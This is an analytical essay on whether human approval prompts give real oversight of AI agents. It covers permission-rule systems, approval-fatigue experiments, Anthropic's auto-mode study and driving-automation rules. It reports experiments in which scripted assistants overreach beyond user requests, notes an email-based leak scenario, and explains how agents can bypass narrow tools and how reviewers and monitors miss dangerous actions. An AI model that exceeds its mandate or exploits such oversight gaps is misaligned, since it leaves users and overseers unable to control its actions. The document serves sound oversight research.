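| Observer | Follows the agent's activity log | An emergency off switch |

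This gives an engineer much more to work with than "moderate collaboration". It also shows why permission rules handle some answers better than others. The ask rule was made for approval prompts, but a collaborator needs other features, such as a shared document and a button for taking over. An auditor could test those features by taking over halfway through a memo and checking that the agent stops writing. A bank that wants H3 could therefore have a checkable requirement, though it would concern the product's design rather than its permissions.

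The roles don't match the levels of the Human Agency Scale one to one. An analyst who answers H4 might want to be a consultant who supplies local knowledge or a collaborator who writes half the memo. H1 resembles the observer's role, but its definition doesn't include an off switch.

A survey could ask about roles directly, such as whether analysts would rather write the memo with the agent, comment on its draft or only approve the final grade. They could choose a different role for each step, and the engineer would know which controls to build. No published survey appears to have asked workers about their tasks in this way.

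### What neither a level nor a role specifies

Suppose the analysts choose to approve the risk grade themselves. The engineer still has to decide when the agent must get their approval. Requiring it before the agent saves the grade lets the analysts keep a wrong grade out of the loan file. If the agent needs approval only before it emails the applicant, a wrong grade could already have changed the interest rate the bank offers.

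Someone also has to decide who approves. Progent and AgentSpec send the prompt to "the user", normally the person running the agent. If that person is a loan officer who earns commission on each loan, they would be approving a grade that affects their own pay. The bank might prefer an analyst with no stake in the deal, and two such analysts for large loans.

The engineer also has to choose which ratios, documents and reasons the approval prompt should display, and how long an analyst should have to consider them. An analyst cannot judge a loan from only its number and a grade of C, or read sixty pages of statements in three minutes.

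If nobody answers, the agent could wait, abandon the action, try another person or go ahead. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the agent proceeds unless the user has cancelled. That would be reasonable for saving a draft memo, but not for sending a refusal. Blocking the action until someone replies is safer for the bank, but an applicant could lose a house if the analyst is on holiday.

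Neither language's published grammar has a field for the approver's job, the information to display or a deadline. The bank would have to build these into the software that shows the prompts, where an auditor who reads only the rules would miss them. The survey contributes only the requirement that a person be involved. The full requirement might be that an analyst who didn't start the run must see the accounts, the main ratios and the agent's reasons, then approve each business-loan grade before the agent saves it. If the analyst hasn't replied by the end of the next working day, the grade remains unsaved and the case goes to the head of lending.

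### One tool in many tasks

The rules for the credit agent assume that the software can detect when the agent is assessing credit risk. It often can't detect which task a general office assistant is doing. Shi and colleagues give the example of an email tool. If a user asks an agent to send Alice an update, the agent has to send an email. If the user asks it to summarise unread messages, any email it sends could be leaking the inbox to an attacker. A rule loose enough for every task won't stop the leak, and tightening it to suit one task will interfere with others.

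Progent deals with this by having a language model write a new set of rules for each request. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. Separate software checks whether a change would let the agent do anything new. If it would, the change needs approval, either from a person or through a process the deployer has automated. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes needed approval. The first set of rules alone reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%, so a model can often work out which tools a request requires. A bank could similarly try using a model to match each request to an O\*NET task and apply that task's level from the survey. Shi and colleagues didn't test that, and a single request could easily involve several tasks with different levels.

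Yan tried to avoid the problem by sorting tools according to their consequences. Users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for consequences they can easily recognise, such as spending money or deleting something. A language model then reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs to determine which consequences the tool could have. To check the model, three people independently labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it.

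On the 100 unseen tools, the language model's action labels exactly matched the human labels 69.0% of the time. Agreement was 90.0% on a measure that ignores missing or extra secondary labels. Simpler methods did worse. On all 120 tools, keyword search exactly matched the human labels 43.3% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the language model.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action to see how the errors would affect permissions. The software let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the share wrongly let through only to 11%. Just 3 of the 120 tools fell below the model's confidence threshold. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs.

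A typical set of tools might be easier for the model than Yan's, but Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, and those could make the results worse. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own, which seems right for a bank. If a ban on changing loan files missed one in seven of the tools that can change them, the bank couldn't honestly tell an auditor that the ban was in force.

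More accurate labels would still not distinguish between different uses of the same tool, because the model labels each tool once, without access to the arguments of a particular call. It would give `send_email` the same label whether the agent was asking for a missing payslip or refusing a loan. In Yan's experiment with users, three of the four categories also mixed actions the user's task required with actions that went beyond it.

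Combining the rules of every task that uses a tool doesn't help much either. When several rules match a call, Yan's software applies the strictest. If the bank did this, and just one task involving email required approval, someone would have to approve every email the agent sent. Applying the most lenient rule instead would remove the approval requirement from the one task that needed it. Task-level rules can work for a tool used in many tasks only if the enforcement point has reliable information about which task the agent is doing.

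The bank can supply that information by running the credit agent separately from the office assistant and having staff start it from a particular loan file. It can also make the tools narrower. Instead of `send_email`, the agent could have `request_document` and `send_credit_decision`, which would both take the applicant's address from the loan file and use the bank's templates. The bank could then let the agent request documents freely and require an analyst's approval for every credit decision, without relying on a model to infer each email's purpose.

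Narrow tools limit an agent only if it has no other way to do the same thing. An agent that can run database commands could change a risk grade without calling `set_risk_grade`. Similarly, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the version of Progent that works without changes to the agent's code can't control the agent's built-in tools, because calls to those tools don't pass through Progent. Before relying on any rule about risk grades, the bank's engineer would have to find every way the agent could change a grade.

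## Does requiring a person's approval produce oversight?

Once every risk grade has to go through an approval prompt, the bank can show that an analyst clicked "approve" before each grade took effect, but not that the analyst would have stopped a bad one. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people stop an agent when a prompt lets them.

### Writing the rules in advance

Yan's experiment has come closest to testing whether stated preferences make good limits. People said in advance which actions an agent could take alone, software enforced their answers, and Yan counted the actions that went through.

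The 113 participants, all US residents who worked outside the software industry, supervised a scripted assistant for one simulated day. It sorted an inbox, arranged a ride to the airport and finished the trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions served the user's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested. For instance, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's bank transactions to help with budgeting.

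Some participants approved or denied every action. For others, a language model let eight actions run and sent ten, including all those that overreached, to the participant. The rest first wrote four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote their own rules |
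|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Yan found that the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1), after adjusting for the order of the actions and the differences between them. The 14.5-point gap between the rule-writers and the automated-review group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

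Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every attempt to access private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only overreach, but just ten participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known this, though, and "never" rules did block 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

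Before the simulated day, Yan also asked everyone eight survey-style questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer answered "never" about an overreach action but then set an "ask" rule that covered it. When the prompt appeared, they approved the action in 24 of those cases (43%). They may have reconsidered, or they may have clicked without thinking.

The rule-writers approved each of the seven overreach actions more often than the other groups did. Selection could explain part of this gap, since the most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts. But it can't explain all of it, because even when the actions blocked by "never" rules are counted, 60% of overreach actions went ahead for the rule-writers, compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps people relax once they have set some rules, though Yan didn't collect their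 reasons.

The rule-writers felt no less in control than anyone else. If the bank asked its analysts whether they felt in charge of the agent, their answers could be just as reassuring under a weak design as under a strong one.

The experiment has several limits. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but then put all later recruits in the rule-writing group to enlarge it. The late recruits didn't create the result, because the gap was larger among the original participants, at 25.0 points, though that comparison includes only 16 rule-writers. No real money or messages were at stake, and a session took about 11 minutes. Yan, the sole author, also decided what counted as overreach. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people who approved every action allowed, and which many travellers would consider helpful. Participants also wrote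 rules for their own assistant, whereas at the bank, averaging, translation and a manager's decisions could distort the analysts' answers.

### One dangerous command

Participants in Yan's experiment saw at most 18 prompts each, while a programmer working with a coding agent can see hundreds in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research vendor, did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

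Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model reviews an agent's tool calls in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but people who approve everything without reading also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could lower the later figure. Cutting the number of prompts would not be enough, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

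Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the agent. It published the study to explain why new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. Fewer interruptions let the agent do more work, and Anthropic advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This doesn't make the 13.6% figure wrong, but Anthropic chose the comparison and what to publish, so an outside team should repeat the study.

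The study also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a check that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post from Anthropic, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and its August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

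The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A credit analyst who will have to answer for a bad loan might read more carefully, but the study can't show how much more. It also doesn't support every kind of automated review. In Yan's experiment, the model picked out all seven overreach actions but could only pass them to a person, and people approved 46% of them. Anthropic's check blocks the action directly, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who by then may have paid little attention to the agent's work.

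Anthropic's usage figures suggest that people pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users also often reject a plan only because they want a different approach. But the difference does show that users are willing to say no when asked about the direction of the work.

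### Why prompts stop working

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified it as a core vulnerability of approving actions one at a time.

Some people turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

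Asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this with a model of a reviewer who tires, not with human subjects, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose an agent attempts 500 actions, ten of them dangerous. If software sends an analyst only the 20 most suspicious, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the analyst catches 17% of those eight, about 1.4 dangerous actions are stopped on average. If it sends all 500 and the analyst catches 5% of the ten, the average falls to 0.5.

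People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An analyst reviewing an agent that is right 99 times out of 100 is in a similar position, as is a driver supervising a car that steers itself. A more accurate agent could therefore make its reviewers less likely to notice the remaining mistakes.

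Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. How closely the practitioners checked requests depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and time pressure. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Software that learns permissions from past behaviour could turn approvals given out of fatigue into an "allow" rule. For the same reason, an absence of overrides doesn't show that an agent is doing well.

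People can check an agent's work and still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a silent defect, one that the standard tests didn't catch. In the first round, participants fixed only 27.8% of these defects. Across both rounds, they did some checking beyond the mandatory test in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. But they tested something that could reveal the defect only 35 times, and in five of those they misread the evidence. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

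Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Skill also seemed to matter, as the seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 16.7%. A bank that gives an analyst three minutes per approval is, in effect, limiting which errors the analyst can catch.

### Policies that require a person

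Governments relied on human approval well before AI agents existed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining it.

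Green argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches. People often follow bad algorithmic advice and override good advice. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. Explaining an algorithm's advice doesn't reliably help either, and can make people trust wrong advice more.

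Green's other objection would hold even if people were good at oversight. Requiring human oversight makes a questionable system look safe and gives its owners someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigation. A bank could similarly cite survey results showing that its analysts want human involvement, add an approval prompt, and then hold the analysts responsible for every grade they click through.

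Most of Green's evidence comes from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check at the time. It is easier to judge whether an agent is about to delete the wrong file. Green also cites a counterexample in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So the evidence doesn't justify saying that people can't oversee software. But Green seems right that whoever proposes human oversight should have to prove that it works. Agencies would test it with practitioners, publish the evidence, get approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring the results.

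*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem grows with time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who stop doing a task lose the skill they need to check it. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agents learn to write smooth explanations. This loop is plausible, but nobody has measured it in a deployed agent.

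There is better evidence for the loss of skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, which are precancerous growths, during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before it was introduced and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could explain some of the drop.

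### Involvement that keeps people's attention

No study has compared different kinds of involvement over months of real work. The limited evidence suggests that people pay most attention when they make a few decisions that they understand and can still change. The high rejection rate for plans is consistent with this, as is an experiment, cited by Salerno and colleagues, in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at points during a task to confirming it all at the end, though a preference isn't evidence of accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing it as a batch. At the bank, an analyst could review the accounts, the memo and the proposed grade together instead of answering a separate prompt for each.

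A clearer display isn't enough by itself to make oversight effective. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't make their final answers meaningfully more accurate.

Having people form their own view first looks more promising. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they recorded a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. This supports having the analyst write a view of the borrower before the agent saves its memo. But Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI. If analysts do too, they might reject the most effective arrangement when surveyed.

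Feedback seems to help too. After their first three tasks, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study learned which of their solutions had failed. In the next round they fixed 51.4% of the silent defects, up from 27.8%. They checked about as often as before but targeted their checks better, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. The effect of seeing a visible failure was shorter-lived. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second sequence, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that it is better to tell reviewers regularly what they missed than to rely on occasional visible failures to make them careful.

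Some decisions don't need anyone's attention. If assessing a loan never requires the applicant's private messages, a rule can block access to them, and it works just as well when reviewers are tired.

### Requiring a result instead of a click

A requirement could specify what reviewers must achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. A bank would find this hard to test directly, because a loan can take years to go bad. Gan and Gan propose a measure that gives results sooner. The organisation chooses a type of error, the share of those errors that reviewers must catch, and the false-alarm rate it will accept. It then plants known errors among verified cases and counts how many the reviewers find.

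The bank might require analysts to catch at least 90% of memos that leave out a debt large enough to change the grade, while sending back no more than 5% of sound memos. Two auditors would interpret that requirement the same way, and both could test it.

The limit on false alarms stops an analyst from passing by rejecting everything. Gan and Gan combine the two rates into a standard measure of how well someone tells good cases from bad:

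d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The bank's target gives 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. An analyst who catches 90% of the bad memos but also sends back half of the sound ones scores 1.28, which is lower than the 1.64 scored by a colleague who catches 50% of the bad memos and sends back 5% of the sound ones.

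The test also needs enough planted errors. If analysts catch 18 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If they catch 90 out of 100, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%, which is still too wide to show that they meet a 90% target. A small bank would have to pool results across analysts or over many months.

Planted errors measure only how well analysts catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. If the bank plants too many, analysts may become more alert than they are in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data in performance reviews. Analysts might also learn to recognise the planted memos without getting better at spotting real mistakes. Someone also has to remove each planted memo before it affects an applicant.

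If the analysts rely on an automated check, the bank should also test them without it. In a hypothetical calculation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the staff's skills have declined. An organisation with a weaker checker catches 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions. American nuclear regulators guard against this kind of decline by requiring reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter to keep an active licence, and by giving every licensee an operating test each year. A bank could similarly have each analyst grade some loans unaided every quarter.

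A requirement about results may also not need a person. If software catches nearly nine in ten dangerous commands and a reviewer adds almost nothing, the deployer has little safety reason to keep the reviewer on that check. But if the requirement exists for another reason, such as an applicant's legal right to a human decision, a high catch rate doesn't meet it.

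## What do the levels of driving automation show?

For more than a decade, carmakers and regulators have had to write down what a person must do while software drives a car. They began with the levels of driving automation, a scale that SAE International, an association of engineers, first published in 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, is usually known by its number, J3016.

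### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

J3016 divides driving into separate jobs and assigns each one to the person or the system:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
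| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | The user, when asked | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

The biggest change for the person comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must always supervise it. At level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must respond when the car alerts them to take over. At level 4 they can fall asleep, because the car will bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

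The last column refers to the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is meant to work. These can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day, the speed and whether there are lane markings. For example, a level 3 feature might work only in slow motorway traffic.

A system's level shows little about its capability unless its operational design domain is also known. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers. A level 3 car that handles rain and mixed traffic on open roads needs much better technology, despite its lower level. J3016 therefore describes a feature by its level and its domain, a combination called a usage specification. The level also depends on which feature is switched on, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 4 in a car park.

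### A vocabulary, by its own account

One of J3016's headings reads "This document is not a specification and imposes no requirements." SAE International calls the levels descriptive and says it would be wrong to call a feature unsafe or non-compliant because it doesn't meet the definition of a particular level.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International says that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. The level reflects what the designers expected of the person, whether or not the person does it. If the person in a level 3 car falls asleep, the feature is still level 3 and the person is still the "fallback-ready user".

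SAE International forbids fractional levels such as 2.5. Each level number names a way of dividing the work between driver and system, and a higher number isn't better. By the same reasoning, a mean of 3.11 on the Human Agency Scale wouldn't describe any division of work between an analyst and an agent.

J3016 is meant to give regulators a framework for requirements, and they have used it that way. Engineers defined each role in it in detail, but an inspector still couldn't enforce the result. A survey term like "moderate collaboration" is much further from being enforceable.

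### What regulators had to add

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 feature. It allows the feature to operate only at speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation thus makes part of the feature's operational design domain a legal limit.

J3016 requires only that the user be "receptive" to a request to take over. Regulation 157 replaces that word with conditions a sensor can detect. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must demand that the driver take over.

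The demand must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest place it can reach and turning on its hazard lights. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless something has failed badly. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in that time, and it must keep driving safely throughout. Before completing the handover, the car must confirm that the driver is paying attention as well as holding the wheel, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

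At level 2, the problem is keeping the driver's attention on the road in the first place. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, it sets these deadlines for a driver who looks away and doesn't look back:

| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then |
|---|---|
| 5 | Asked the driver to look at the road |
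| 8 | Repeated the request more intensely, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | Told the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 | Started bringing itself to a safe stop |

If this sequence ends in an automatic stop more than once in a trip, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car.

Regulation 171 also varies its wording according to how an inspector could check each requirement. "The system shall" introduces something the car must always do, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" is for things that circumstances may sometimes prevent. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that are easier to check by examining the design than by watching the car. A single document can therefore include both strict and looser rules while making clear that they are not equally testable.

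But the monitoring only covers what a camera can detect. UNECE concedes that the system is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A driver can count as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as a fifth of a second, although manufacturers must have a way of dealing with drivers who keep looking away briefly.

This limit matters more as the rules loosen. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a UNECE working party endorsed changes in January 2026 that would let level 2 cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, and let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The council objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else and still be legally responsible for everything the car does. GlobalAutoRegs records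 that Norway's delegate welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought the changes might bring level 2 systems too close to automated driving.

The European Union has extended attention monitoring beyond cars that steer themselves. According to EUR-Lex, its technical requirements for systems that warn distracted drivers have applied to new vehicles in general since 7 July 2026, with extra time for small-series and special-purpose vehicles.

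### Who is responsible, and how safe is enough

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a single legal test instead of levels. A car counts as driving itself only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A level 2 car fails this test however well it drives, because somebody has to supervise it.

Under the Act, while an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for that instead. If the car asks the user to take over, responsibility returns to the user once a set period has passed. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. The government planned to have the whole scheme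 in place in the second half of 2027.

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring them on the road. The cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on this evidence than on pass-or-fail tests.

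The new rules still allow features that rely on a person. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, such a feature must verify that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is ready or responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

The rules are set out in two instruments with the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 lets countries recognise one another's approvals. CTV News reports that a UN official told AFP he expected it to enter into force in January 2027. The other instrument, a global technical regulation, binds manufacturers in a country only once that country has written it into its own law, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones.

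In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government mainly acts afterwards. An order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021 and amended in 2025 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or level 2 systems. NHTSA can then investigate and seek a recall. This approach produced the most detailed public record of what happens when a company asks people to supervise a car.

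### Supervising at level 2

Tesla describes Autopilot as a level 2 system, so drivers have to watch the road at all times. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Throughout the investigation, NHTSA noticed a pattern of crashes that drivers could have avoided, because anyone paying attention would have seen the hazard.

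About half of the 956 crashes were unrelated to Autopilot or had too little data. NHTSA sorted the remaining 467 into three categories, InsideEVs reports. The largest contained 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in the investigation. It blamed a mismatch between how much Autopilot let drivers do and its weak system for keeping them engaged.

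These figures show that some drivers failed to supervise Autopilot, even though Tesla had told them to and their lives depended on it. We can't tell from them whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they leave out how far people drove with it and how often they would have crashed without it.

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering all its models with Autopilot, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The company sent the cars new software that added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering. According to Teslarati, the software also suspended drivers from using automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

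By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it measures installation, and NHTSA had already begun to doubt whether the remedy worked. It opened a second inquiry in April 2024, after at least 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, the update made no difference they could find to when the warnings began. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it, according to F&I and Showroom's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024).

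Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the update failed, since even a good update wouldn't prevent every crash. The camera test is stronger evidence of failure because it shows that drivers could defeat one safeguard as easily as before.

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, also requires supervision. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of the system to a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

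Other carmakers' safeguards were weak too. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, published its first ratings of how well level 2 systems keep drivers attentive. Its testers covered cameras, looked down and took their hands off the wheel to see how each car responded. Of the 14 systems, none rated good, one, from Lexus, rated acceptable, two rated marginal and 11 rated poor. The Tesla software it tested predated the recall.

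No system did well on every safeguard the institute tested, but at least one system did well on each. Carmakers could therefore have built a better system with technology already on sale. At the time, no US federal standard required them to.

### Taking over at level 3

Level 3 is meant to solve the supervision problem by letting people stop watching, but it creates another problem because someone who has been reading email must suddenly drive.

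*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, pooled 129 studies and found that people took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. That average comes from mostly urgent simulated events and can hide slow individuals. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing dangerous was happening. Their responses took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some of them would have missed Regulation 157's ten-second mark, by which time a car under that regulation could have begun to stop. They might have been faster in an emergency, but in a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers with seven and generally drove worse.

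A driver can also be holding the wheel without yet being in full control. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a simulated car handed over control. A regulator who measured only the time until the driver touched the wheel would miss most of that period. Regulation 157's attention check helps, but it can confirm only where the driver is looking, and a driver can look at a junction before understanding what the other cars are doing.

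Few people have bought level 3 cars. Honda leased 100 in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz won approval for its Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 that December and later sold it in Germany and two American states. At first it worked only in slow motorway traffic. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its level 3 system because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class and promoted a more capable level 2 system instead. General Motors still plans to launch a feature in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road.

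This doesn't prove that people can't do what level 3 requires of them. The systems were expensive and worked on few roads, so buyers had good reasons to decline them regardless of how quickly drivers could take over. But the maker of a level 3 system has to accept responsibility for the driving and build a reliable way to return control to a person. With level 2, it can sell many of the same conveniences and leave the responsibility with the driver.

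### What the public wanted

Researchers have also asked the public how safe automated cars must be, which is the closest equivalent in driving to asking workers how much human involvement a task needs. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China and concluded that the public would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

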